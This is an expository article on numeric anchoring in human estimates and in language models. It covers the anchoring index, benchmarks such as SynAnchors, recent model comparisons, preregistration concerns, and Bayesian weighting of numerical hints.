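# Numeric anchoring in language model estimates and forecasts

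## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of numerical estimates to shift toward a number the estimator has just seen, even when that number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have studied it in people for half a century, and researchers have more recently looked for it in language models, which now also produce estimates and forecasts.

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for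 accuracy did not reduce the effect.

This counts as an error because the number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so two groups who ignored it should have given about the same estimates.

The number on the wheel is an anchor, a number that appears before or within a question and may pull the answer toward it. It is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the answer. An informative anchor is evidence, such as a market price, the average forecast of professional economists, or last month's inflation rate in a question about this month's. The same number can be either, depending on its source. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave language models identical numbers under two descriptions, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable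 reference source. The difference between the two pulls shows how much the described source affects the model's answer. The random-number generator's output should have no pull. There is no single correct pull for the reliable source, because it depends on what information the estimator already has, and Jhang points out that a model that already has the exact answer may reasonably ignore both numbers.

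### The anchoring index

A raw difference like 45 minus 25 is hard to compare with a difference in miles or dollars. To address this, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants, who judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor before giving their own estimate. This makes the anchors about equally extreme for every question, so results from different questions can be pooled. For one quantity, a length in miles, the median estimate was 800 without an anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

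The anchoring index then divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The median estimate rose by a little over a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The index is negative when estimates move away from the anchor.

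The index's formula does not include the true answer, so the index measures how strongly the anchors pull estimates but not how accurate those estimates are. Two anchors close to the truth could both produce a high index and improve the estimates. The index also does not show whether one anchor pulls harder than the other, which is one reason to keep an unanchored group.

For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, plain subtraction misleads. Suppose the anchors are 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the median estimates after them are 10,000 and 100,000. The ordinary index is 90,000/999,000, about 0.09, which looks like almost no pull. Yet the two groups differ by a factor of ten. Taking logarithms first repairs this:

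$$\text{log anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

In the example, the estimates differ by a factor of 10 and the anchors by a factor of 1,000, so the log index is 1/3. Jhang calculates this version separately for each question, with the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. The denominator is then always about 0.81 (apart from rounding of the anchors), and two estimates that differ by 10 percent give an index of about 0.12. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the log index can't be used for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as growth rates and temperatures.

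### How strong the pull is in people

Human studies usually find an index of around 0.4 to 0.6, according to the literature cited in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). The wheel of fortune study falls slightly below that range, as does a study of German trial judges described in Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's review *Anchoring effect*. The judges, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, read a rape case with a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, for an index of roughly 0.36.

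The largest summary of this literature is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. It reports a standardized difference (Hedges' g) of 0.825, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884, which means that the groups' average estimates lie about four fifths of a standard deviation apart. Publication bias in the field is extensive, but the effect stays large after correction for it. It may be more useful to know that about 94 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, with sampling error accounting for the rest. The size of the effect depends so heavily on the set-up that there is no single value to compare a language model with.

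The meta-analysis finds weaker or absent anchoring effects when the anchor is a random number, when it belongs to a different dimension from the answer (such as a height before a question about width), and when people see it without having to compare it with anything. Incentives, debiasing interventions, and information about whether the anchor is too high or too low are also associated with smaller effects. These findings mostly come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such factors experimentally in a preregistered study with 1,968 participants. More extreme anchors and mental load increased the effect, while debiasing and making the anchor less indicative of the answer reduced it. People who said they knew more about the subject moved less toward the anchor. Incentives made little or no difference, as Tversky and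 Kahneman found in 1974, which casts some doubt on the meta-analysis's result for incentives.

The wheel of fortune experiment made random numbers the textbook example of anchors, but their effect is weaker and has not always replicated. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The digits predicted the stated prices for every product. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review of replications on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2010 experiment with a very similar design and similar results, and two others that used dice rolled in front of the participants and found no effect. People may ignore a number when they can see that it is random, but the dice experiments also asked for selling prices instead of buying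 prices, which could also explain the different result. Another possible explanation for anchoring on random numbers is that participants mistake the digits for a hint. In a related experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about 34 percent of participants said they found the anchor informative, but the link between anchor and answer was four times weaker among them than among the others, the opposite of what this explanation would predict.

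The evidence for anchoring with ordinary comparison questions is stronger. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated tests of 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and anchoring was among the effects that replicated. The LessWrong review compared the raw numbers and found that the anchors had moved the estimates less than in the original study on every question, although the standardized effect size was larger. A standardized effect is divided by the spread of the answers, so it can grow just because people agree more with each other. The two effect sizes also came from different designs and calculations, which may fully explain the discrepancy. The anchoring index does not divide by the spread. This difference matters for language models because their repeated answers to one question are often close together, so a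 small shift can look very large when measured in standard deviations.

These averages are of little use for judging how susceptible a given person is to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable.

### Psychological accounts

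Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect as insufficient adjustment. In their account, people start from the anchor, adjust in the direction that seems right, and stop too early, perhaps at the first value they find acceptable. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 upward gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from the result, which was lower for the second group. Mussweiler and colleagues object that a plausible anchor gives people no reason to adjust, yet plausible anchors still influence estimates. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for the one-directional movement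 away from the anchor that the account implies and found no evidence of it.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed an explanation called selective accessibility. To decide whether the share of African countries in the United Nations is above or below 65 percent, a person considers whether it might be 65 percent and recalls facts that would fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent with more countries than one can keep in mind. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person is asked for an estimate, so the estimate is based on them. In one test, German participants compared the average price of a car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks and then had to recognize words as quickly as possible. They recognized names like Mercedes and BMW faster after the high anchor, and names like VW faster after the low one. The account also explains why a number attached to the height of the Brandenburg Gate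 has less influence on estimates of its width, since facts about height are of little use in estimating width. However, Harris and colleagues reported failures to replicate one of the account's key results in 2019, and the patterns in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* fit it less well than they fit adjustment, or accounts that tie anchoring to noise in people's judgments.

Both of these accounts assume that the anchor changes what a person believes about the quantity. Frederick and Mochon argued in 2012 that it may only change how the person uses the response scale. After thinking about 10 percent, 30 percent feels like a lot. Someone who believes that African countries make up "a fair share" of the United Nations may then write 25 instead of 35 without having changed that belief. If so, the effect should disappear when the person answers in some other way, such as by naming another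 group of countries of about the same size. This view alone has trouble explaining the Brandenburg Gate result, because height and width are both measured in meters, and a distorted sense of meters should carry over fully from one to the other.

The dispute is still open, though the accounts may be compatible. Mussweiler and colleagues themselves suspect that "anchoring" covers several processes that produce the same outcome.

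### Effects that look like anchoring

An estimate can end up near a number for reasons that call for a different diagnosis, and often a different remedy.

Reasonable use of a hint is the most important of these. An estate agent who values a house higher after seeing a higher asking price is using evidence, since asking prices track value to some extent. The agent makes a mistake only by adjusting the valuation more than the evidence warrants, and how much it warrants depends on what else the agent knows. Even an experimenter's odd question can look like a hint. The LessWrong review gives the example of aliens who ask an abducted human whether they built their star drive more or less than 40 million years ago. A sensible person would let that number influence their guess.

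A model may also copy the anchor, which is cruder than being pulled toward it. Huang and colleagues put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. If a model that normally answers 6 now answers 9, the anchor has pulled its answer. If it answers 114, it may have repeated the only number in the prompt without estimating anything. Across many answers, copying produces a spike exactly at the anchor, while a pull shifts the whole distribution. Even so, a match between answer and anchor is weak evidence about the process behind it, as Jhang warns in the case of percentages.

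Anchoring also differs from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user. For example, a model that would have estimated 28 percent may answer 40 percent after a user writes that the figure is surely about 40. The answer changes because someone holds that opinion. Attributing the 40 to a random-number generator can distinguish the two effects, since it should remove sycophancy but not anchoring.

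Round-number clustering means giving multiples of 5, 10 or 100 more often than the quantity warrants. It can look like anchoring. For example, a forecaster who answers 70 percent without seeing any number may seem to be pulled toward 68 percent when giving the same answer after seeing that figure. Only an unanchored control condition can reveal that the forecaster gives the same answer in both cases.

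### Language models as test subjects

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word or number). The program picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. A model's estimate of "45" is therefore one draw from a distribution, and the next draw may be 40. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and a reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

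Researchers can test the same model with both a high and a low anchor because a fresh prompt carries no trace of the previous one, whereas a person who has seen one anchor cannot unsee it. Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times with each anchor and computed the index from the medians. They then took its absolute value, because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions. As a result, random differences between the two sets of answers cannot cancel out, and even a model unaffected by the anchors would score somewhat above zero. They therefore counted a question as clearly anchored only if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For prompts that mention a number without asking for a comparison, such as the slot machine, they used the average relative change from the model's unanchored answer, which captures any shift, including one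 away from the anchor.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) compared answers with and without a preceding comparison question. It used an 11-point percentage scale, which is coarse enough that it can hide a small pull toward the anchor.

Researchers can also measure anchoring directly from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) has the model choose among several candidate values and measures the shift in their probability-weighted average, divided by their range. If the candidates run from 10 to 60 and the average rises from 30 to 35 when the anchor is added, the shift is 5/50, or 0.1. A second measure, total variation distance, records how much the probabilities change overall, including changes that leave the average the same. Neither measure is an anchoring index, because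 neither divides by the distance between two anchors, so a shift of 0.1 is not comparable with an index of 0.1.

A language model has probably read about the classic anchoring experiments, which is rarely a problem with human participants. The African-countries question appears in many textbooks and articles with its anchors of 10 and 65, so a model may recall the right answer or the published result. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) keeps the two anchors but asks about other groups, such as the percentage of Asian, South American or French-speaking countries in the United Nations. This makes the model less likely to recite the original experiment, though it may still recognize it.

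## Experiments with irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Researchers began publishing anchoring experiments on commercial chatbots in 2024. Nguyen, in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, ran randomised trials on GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, and found that a high or low value mentioned earlier in the prompt moved all four models' forecasts. Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported similar shifts in GPT models, though its hints were facts and expert opinions, which can be legitimate grounds for changing an estimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

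The early results did not show whether models were only repeating what they had read about the famous experiments. *Anchors in the Machine*, which used rewritten United Nations questions, suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation. It measured the probabilities that six open models assigned to candidate answers, and the anchors mostly shifted probability toward answers near them. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Three small models, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, ranked highest on a score that combines the shift with an estimate of how much the anchor contributed to it.

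*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several biases, and anchoring was the only one on which the models consistently moved in the same direction as people. On the other biases they moved the opposite way, with a single exception in one model. Anchoring therefore does not appear to be part of a general tendency to imitate human errors, although the anchoring result is based on just five questions.

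### The SynAnchors benchmark

Huang and colleagues collected 100 questions in a dataset called SynAnchors. In 60 of them, the model first has to answer whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate it. In the other 40, an unrelated sentence containing a random number, like the one about the slot machine, comes before a factual question.

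DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from human-written examples. Human annotators then filtered the drafts, looked up the true values, and kept questions that the models could not answer from memory. During the test, each model had a standing instruction to answer briefly, avoid full sentences and never refuse. Most of the models therefore had to answer immediately, while the two reasoning models could still work through the question first.

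A comparison question counted as anchored under the rule described earlier, an index above 0.4 and a statistically significant difference. A random-number question counted if the difference was significant and the answers with the extra sentence differed from those without it by more than 20 percent on average. The results for the eleven models were as follows:

| Model | Average anchoring index (comparison questions) | Comparison questions anchored | Random-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
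|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
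| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The study's headline range of 22 to 61 percent comes from the last column, which combines two quite different situations. On the random-number questions alone, the range is wider, from 5 percent for Qwen3-235B to 67.5 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Eight of the eleven models were anchored less often by a random number than by a comparison question, and the gap is especially large for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Larger models seem fairly good at ignoring an obviously irrelevant number, but they are worse at ignoring one that the user has just asked them to think about, a difference also found in human studies.

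The comparison anchors are also not clearly irrelevant, since a model that knows little about Norway could reasonably take the 2,500 fjords as a hint. Some of the questions have no correct answer. When Jhang reused the 60 comparison questions a year later, 24 failed his eligibility check, 19 of them because they asked about topics such as personal preferences, bargaining or compensation. A figure mentioned in a salary negotiation is often relevant. The 40 random-number questions are therefore better evidence about irrelevant anchors.

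The 20 percent threshold used for those questions does not allow for random variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model puts a pelican's weight at 5 kilograms half the time and 8 kilograms the other half, whether or not the prompt mentions a slot machine. If we pair its answers at random, they differ by about 24 percent on average, which is above the threshold. Discarding the highest and lowest 15 percent of answers, as Huang and colleagues did, would barely change this. The significance test should still exclude most such cases, because it requires a consistent difference between the two sets of answers. But a very small consistent shift is then enough for a model with variable answers to count as anchored, while a model that nearly always gives the same answer has to shift by 20 percent. If small models answer more variably, this exaggerates their disadvantage. Comparing two sets of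 answers to the same unanchored prompt would show by how much.

The measure also counts shifts away from the slot machine's number, and an odd opening sentence might change a model's answers even without a number in it. A control prompt with a sentence like "The slot machine was out of order" could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the sentence. Without that control, the random-number column shows how easily an irrelevant sentence changes each model's answers, and anchoring is only one possible reason.

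The comparison questions have a strict threshold for counting an answer as anchored. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune result, with its index of 0.36, would not have met it. Comparison anchors may therefore have had some effect on the two thirds of Qwen3-235B's answers that the table does not count as anchored.

Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people, whose anchoring index they put at 0.4 to 0.6. This is true of GPT-4o-mini and five small open models, six of the eleven tested. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models fall below the human range. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions and taking absolute values raises the models' averages.

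Model size may explain the low scores at the bottom of the table, which Huang and colleagues attribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are much larger than most of the other models, and the benchmark did not test the same model with and without reasoning. On the random-number questions, GPT-4o, which showed no visible reasoning, did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1.

### Newer models and known answers

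Two studies from 2026 separate irrelevant anchors from informative ones more carefully. In August, Borjigin and colleagues published AnchorBench, a benchmark that distinguishes plausible from irrelevant anchors and varies how the number enters the prompt. In November, Jhang reported results for much newer models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at both low and high reasoning settings. He also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, the latter with reasoning switched off.

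Jhang published his hypotheses and analysis plan on October 22, before collecting the main data. The main test had 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 that he wrote. In the irrelevant condition, the model is told that the number is random, says whether the true value is higher or lower, and then gives an estimate. This test is more demanding than either half of SynAnchors because the model has to think about the number, as in the comparison questions, but also has an explicit reason to disregard it.

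Jhang ran most prompts only once, so the results depend on averaging over many questions, whereas Huang and colleagues collected many answers to each question. Jhang used command-line tools to access every model except Qwen3-8B. Researchers cannot see all the instructions a model receives through these tools, so the same model might behave somewhat differently in another application.

When the models gave a single direct answer, Qwen3-8B had an average log anchoring index of about 0.95. For a true value of 600, Jhang's anchors would be 400 and 900, and this index corresponds to estimates of roughly 410 and 880. The model was practically returning a number that the prompt had just described as random. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which in the same example means estimates of about 590 and 610. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices. (Asking for several estimates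 at once changed some of these figures considerably, and in opposite directions for the two open models.)

These small indices are weaker evidence of resistance to anchoring than they look, because a model that can recall a mountain's height will give that height after either a low or a high anchor. Its index will be zero even if it would be anchored on a question whose answer it can't reliably recall. Jhang anticipated this problem and first tried ten other questions on each model. GPT-6.1 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall too many of the answers, so he dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them and only described their results. He had planned no such tests for Qwen3-8B, which served as a benchmark.

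For the remaining two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, the index was not significantly above zero. Jhang points out that results of this kind don't establish that random numbers have no effect. He had set 0.10 as the smallest index worth caring about, which corresponds to estimates about 8 percent apart, and a nonsignificant result doesn't by itself rule out an effect of that size.

Most of the questions came from a dataset whose makers had selected them for being unfamiliar to models, but newer models know more, so a benchmark of obscure facts can gradually turn into a test of knowledge. If anchoring scores fall from one generation of models to the next, the cause could be better memory, better judgment about which numbers to ignore, or both.

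*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tested gpt-oss-120b on two sets of questions with anchors, one about general knowledge and the other about invented quantities, which the model could not know. The median index was exactly zero on the general-knowledge questions. On the invented ones it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially gave the anchor as its answer. The same model had an index of 0.039 in Jhang's study, but that low score seems to reflect the questions more than any general resistance to anchors.

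The high score is also hard to interpret. If a prompt mentions only one number in connection with an invented quantity, the model has no other information, so using that number as its estimate is arguably rational. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives this interpretation equal weight. A better test would ask about a quantity the model cannot know and also attribute the number to a random-number generator, as Jhang did. A model that still returned the number would clearly be making a mistake.

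The same experiment varied two other parts of the prompt, and neither made much difference. Naming the psychological effect under study raised the index slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01, when the model had no assigned personality. The index should have fallen if models avoided anchoring whenever they recognized the test. Assigning the model a more or less agreeable personality also had little effect. When the prompt did not name the effect, the index on invented quantities was 0.90 for the less agreeable personality and 0.96 for the more agreeable one. A tendency to agree with the user is therefore unlikely to explain much of this result.

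gpt-oss-120b did not show the partial anchoring typical of people, who let an anchor influence them even when they know something about the quantity. This may be partly because the paper reports medians, which can hide a few questions on which the anchor shifted the model's answer. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, however, Owusu and Feldman find a gradual relationship across several Llama and Qwen models, with more confident models less anchored even when they were wrong. They also find that high anchors have a stronger effect than low ones, which an index based only on the difference between the two would not reveal.

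Forecasting falls between recalling known facts and estimating invented quantities. Training data can give a good model a lot of information about inflation, but not next month's rate. Tests on facts that a model can already recall therefore probably understate how much an irrelevant number could affect its forecasts. Tests on invented quantities probably overstate the effect, because a forecaster nearly always has other information to use.

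### How much the set-up matters

The studies so far disagree about whether models anchor weakly, strongly or hardly at all, and part of the reason is that each chose its own models, questions and wording. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, examined how far such choices alone could change the conclusion. She combined:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
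- three system prompts (one with a human-like persona, one with an incentive, and none)
- three distances of the anchor
- three ways of presenting it (in a comparison question, embedded in the prompt, or mentioned incidentally)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either kept or removed them

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, and she calculated an anchoring index for each.

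The indices ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, and each would look like a reasonable experiment on its own. Testing several models doesn't prevent this if the researcher also chooses which ones to report. In Vaccaro's example, a paper reports consistent, human-like anchoring in three models from different families, after a search through many combinations that showed something else. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so this could happen without any intent to deceive.

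Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. She also does not break the range down by factor, so we can't tell from her results which choices matter most. The other experiments suggest that the question can matter a great deal, given the jump from 0 to about 1 in gpt-oss-120b. The choice of model can matter almost as much, with indices of 0.04 and 0.95 on Jhang's questions. The way the number enters the prompt also mattered in SynAnchors, where comparison questions anchored GPT-4o almost three times as often as random-number sentences did. Personas had little effect in the one model that *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested with them.

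Some of the range may also be noise. Each of Vaccaro's versions uses a single question, and an index from one question is much less stable than an average over 50 or 60. A small distance between the anchors can amplify the noise, because the index divides the difference between the median estimates by that distance. If chance alone makes the medians after the high and low anchors differ by 10, anchors 200 apart give an index of 0.05 or −0.05, depending on which median is higher, and either looks like no anchoring. Anchors 20 apart give 0.5, which looks like a typical human effect, or −0.5, which looks like a strong reverse effect. Studies with many questions would therefore not necessarily disagree as much as these versions do.

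The negative values are especially suspect for this reason. Some could be real, since Huang and colleagues also saw models move away from the anchor on a few questions. But researchers who claim a reverse effect should show that it persists when the anchors are far apart and the model answers many times.

If a model answers the same question 100 times after a high irrelevant number and 100 times after a low one, and the answers differ clearly, then the number changed the answers to that prompt. But a study with a single prompt can't measure how susceptible the model is in general, because a different question or wording might have given a very different result. Likewise, if the study finds no effect, other prompts might still show one. This limitation hardly matters to someone who uses one fixed prompt to produce a forecast every week. They can change the irrelevant numbers in their prompt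 and see whether the forecast moves, which is likely to be more informative than any published average.

For general claims, Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their plan in advance, including the exact models and prompts, and disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. Jhang's study follows much of this advice. A published plan prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards, but Vaccaro acknowledges that the prompt is still one arbitrary choice among thousands. To address this, she suggests that researchers could commit in advance to a set of models and wordings and report all the results.

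Such a set could also include numbers in images. The experiments described here present the anchor as text, but a model that reads images may see an irrelevant number on a price tag or in the corner of a chart, and that number may affect it differently than one in text.

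## Why a model moves toward a number it is given

A model that moves its estimate toward a number has not necessarily made a mistake. The shift is a bias only if three premises hold:

1. The number itself moved the estimate.
2. The number carried no information about the answer.
3. The model had no good reason to think that it did.

If all three premises are true, the model changed its estimate for no reason. Most anchoring experiments focus on the first premise and assume the other two.

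### Testing the premises

SynAnchors had no control prompt to separate the effect of a number from that of the sentence around it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* compares a prompt in which the slot machine stops on a number with a control in which it stops on a string of X's of the same token length. Relative to the control, the average estimate across 100 questions fell after low anchors and rose after high ones in all four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The average shifts were between 2 and 20 percent of the range of the answer options.

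Strictly speaking, the claim that the number carried no information is often false. Jhang's "random" numbers were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. The anchors in Huang and colleagues' comparison questions lie between half and twice the true value. Owusu and Feldman had a slot machine stop on 64 or 79 before asking Gandhi's age at death, which was 78. A model with a poor first guess would usually improve it by moving toward numbers like these. But nothing in the prompt shows how the researchers chose the number, so any improvement would be luck. Moving toward the number is justified only if the prompt gives the model a reason to trust it.

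One explanation is that a model learns from its training text that a number right before a question tends to matter. This is reasonable, since people seldom put a number in a question for no reason, and almost every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer.

This reply works well for comparison questions like the one about Norway's fjords, but it is much weaker for another SynAnchors prompt, which mentions 939 socks in a drawer and then asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest. It fails when the prompt states that the number came from a random-number generator, unless the model has reason to doubt the prompt.

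Base models learn to predict text, including text by people who were themselves anchored. A base model that gives an anchored answer may therefore be making a good prediction of what a person would write. If so, it is odd to call the anchoring unjustified, even though the answer may still be a poor forecast. That criticism fits instruction-tuned models better, because their users ask them for the answer itself.

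Jhang's experiment tests the reply most directly because he gave each model the same numbers with two different descriptions. The table shows the average log anchoring index over 50 questions when the models gave a single direct answer.

| Model | Number described as random | Same number from a "reliable reference source" | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
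| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway to a number from a reliable source and hardly at all toward the same number from a random generator, so their response depended on the number's source. This also makes their low scores for random numbers more convincing, because models that had simply recalled the answers and stuck to them would not have moved toward the reliable source's number either. Memory could still be part of the explanation, since a model may give up a correct answer when a trusted source contradicts it. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning did not move toward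 either kind of number, but we can conclude little from this because it may have memorized the answers.

The results for the two open models are too noisy to interpret. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers is 0.95, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.23, which is weak evidence that the model generally returns the random number it is given. The index for gpt-oss-120b is 0.04, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.98, which is equally weak evidence that it ignores random numbers. A few wildly wrong answers could explain the wide intervals, because on this scale a single answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the average over 50 questions by 0.17.

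Jhang had dropped the comparison between the two descriptions from his formal tests for every model, so the differences in the table are descriptive. For GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though, the differences are large compared with their intervals.

### How much weight a hint deserves

When the number is a real hint, the estimate should move, and Bayes' rule gives the distance. Suppose an estimator expects a value of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A source whose errors have a standard deviation of 40 then suggests 160. If both uncertainties are normally distributed and the source's errors are independent of the estimator's, the hint earns this weight:

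$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{hint}}^2} = \frac{20^2}{20^2 + 40^2} = \frac{400}{2000} = 0.2$$

The new estimate is 100 + 0.2 × (160 − 100) = 112. If the same source had suggested 40, the estimate would have been 88. The anchoring index for these two hints is (112 − 88) / (160 − 40) = 0.2, the same as the weight. A rational estimator would therefore have an index of 0.2 here, and an index of 0 or 0.5 would be a mistake.

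A random number should get a weight of 0, however uncertain the estimator is. The weight of a real hint depends heavily on how much the estimator already knows. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, the estimator should give the same hint a weight of about 0.015 and almost ignore it. With a standard deviation of 200, the weight is 0.96, and the estimator should answer with almost exactly the hinted number.

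A number whose origin is unclear is an intermediate case. If, after seeing the 160, the estimator thinks it equally likely to be a hint or meaningless, its best estimate is 106, halfway between 112 and 100. This gives the 160 a weight of 0.1. So some pull from an unexplained number can be reasonable, and to that extent it is right to reply that numbers are usually there for a reason.

The formula also assumes that the hint comes from separate information. If the source's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the estimator's own, the 160 in the example would get no weight, because it would add nothing to what the estimator already knew. This matters a great deal for a consensus forecast or a market price, which reflects much of the news a forecaster has already read.

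The formula is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can directly observe the model's own standard deviation. The spread of its unanchored answers is an unreliable substitute, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times. Researchers have instead compared questions on which a model's knowledge clearly differs, or used the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

### Knowledge and confidence

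*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested known facts and invented quantities, which are close to the two extremes of the formula. gpt-oss-120b had an index near 0 for the facts and near 1 for the invented quantities. An estimator that treated every anchor as an honest hint and weighted it correctly would get similar values, so these results can't separate bias from good reasoning.

On 3 to 4 percent of the questions about invented quantities, the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher than an implausibly small anchor. It was therefore not just copying the anchor, and its estimates seem to reflect some expectation of size even for things that do not exist.

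The typical human index, about 0.49 according to the paper, falls between the extremes, probably because people usually know something about the quantity. The paper includes no questions about partly known quantities, and it tested anchoring on only one model.

Owusu and Feldman studied anchoring when a model has partial knowledge of the answer. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies. The Llama and Qwen families each supplied a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version (trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). For each question, they fixed nine candidate answers and calculated the probability the model gave each one, first without an anchor and then after the slot-machine sentence. They defined a model's confidence as the highest probability it gave any candidate without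 the anchor.

Confident models changed their probabilities less. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence went with a decrease of about 0.04 in total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities change overall. Once the analysis included confidence, the accuracy of the model's unanchored estimate made no significant difference. The results were similar with 99 questions.

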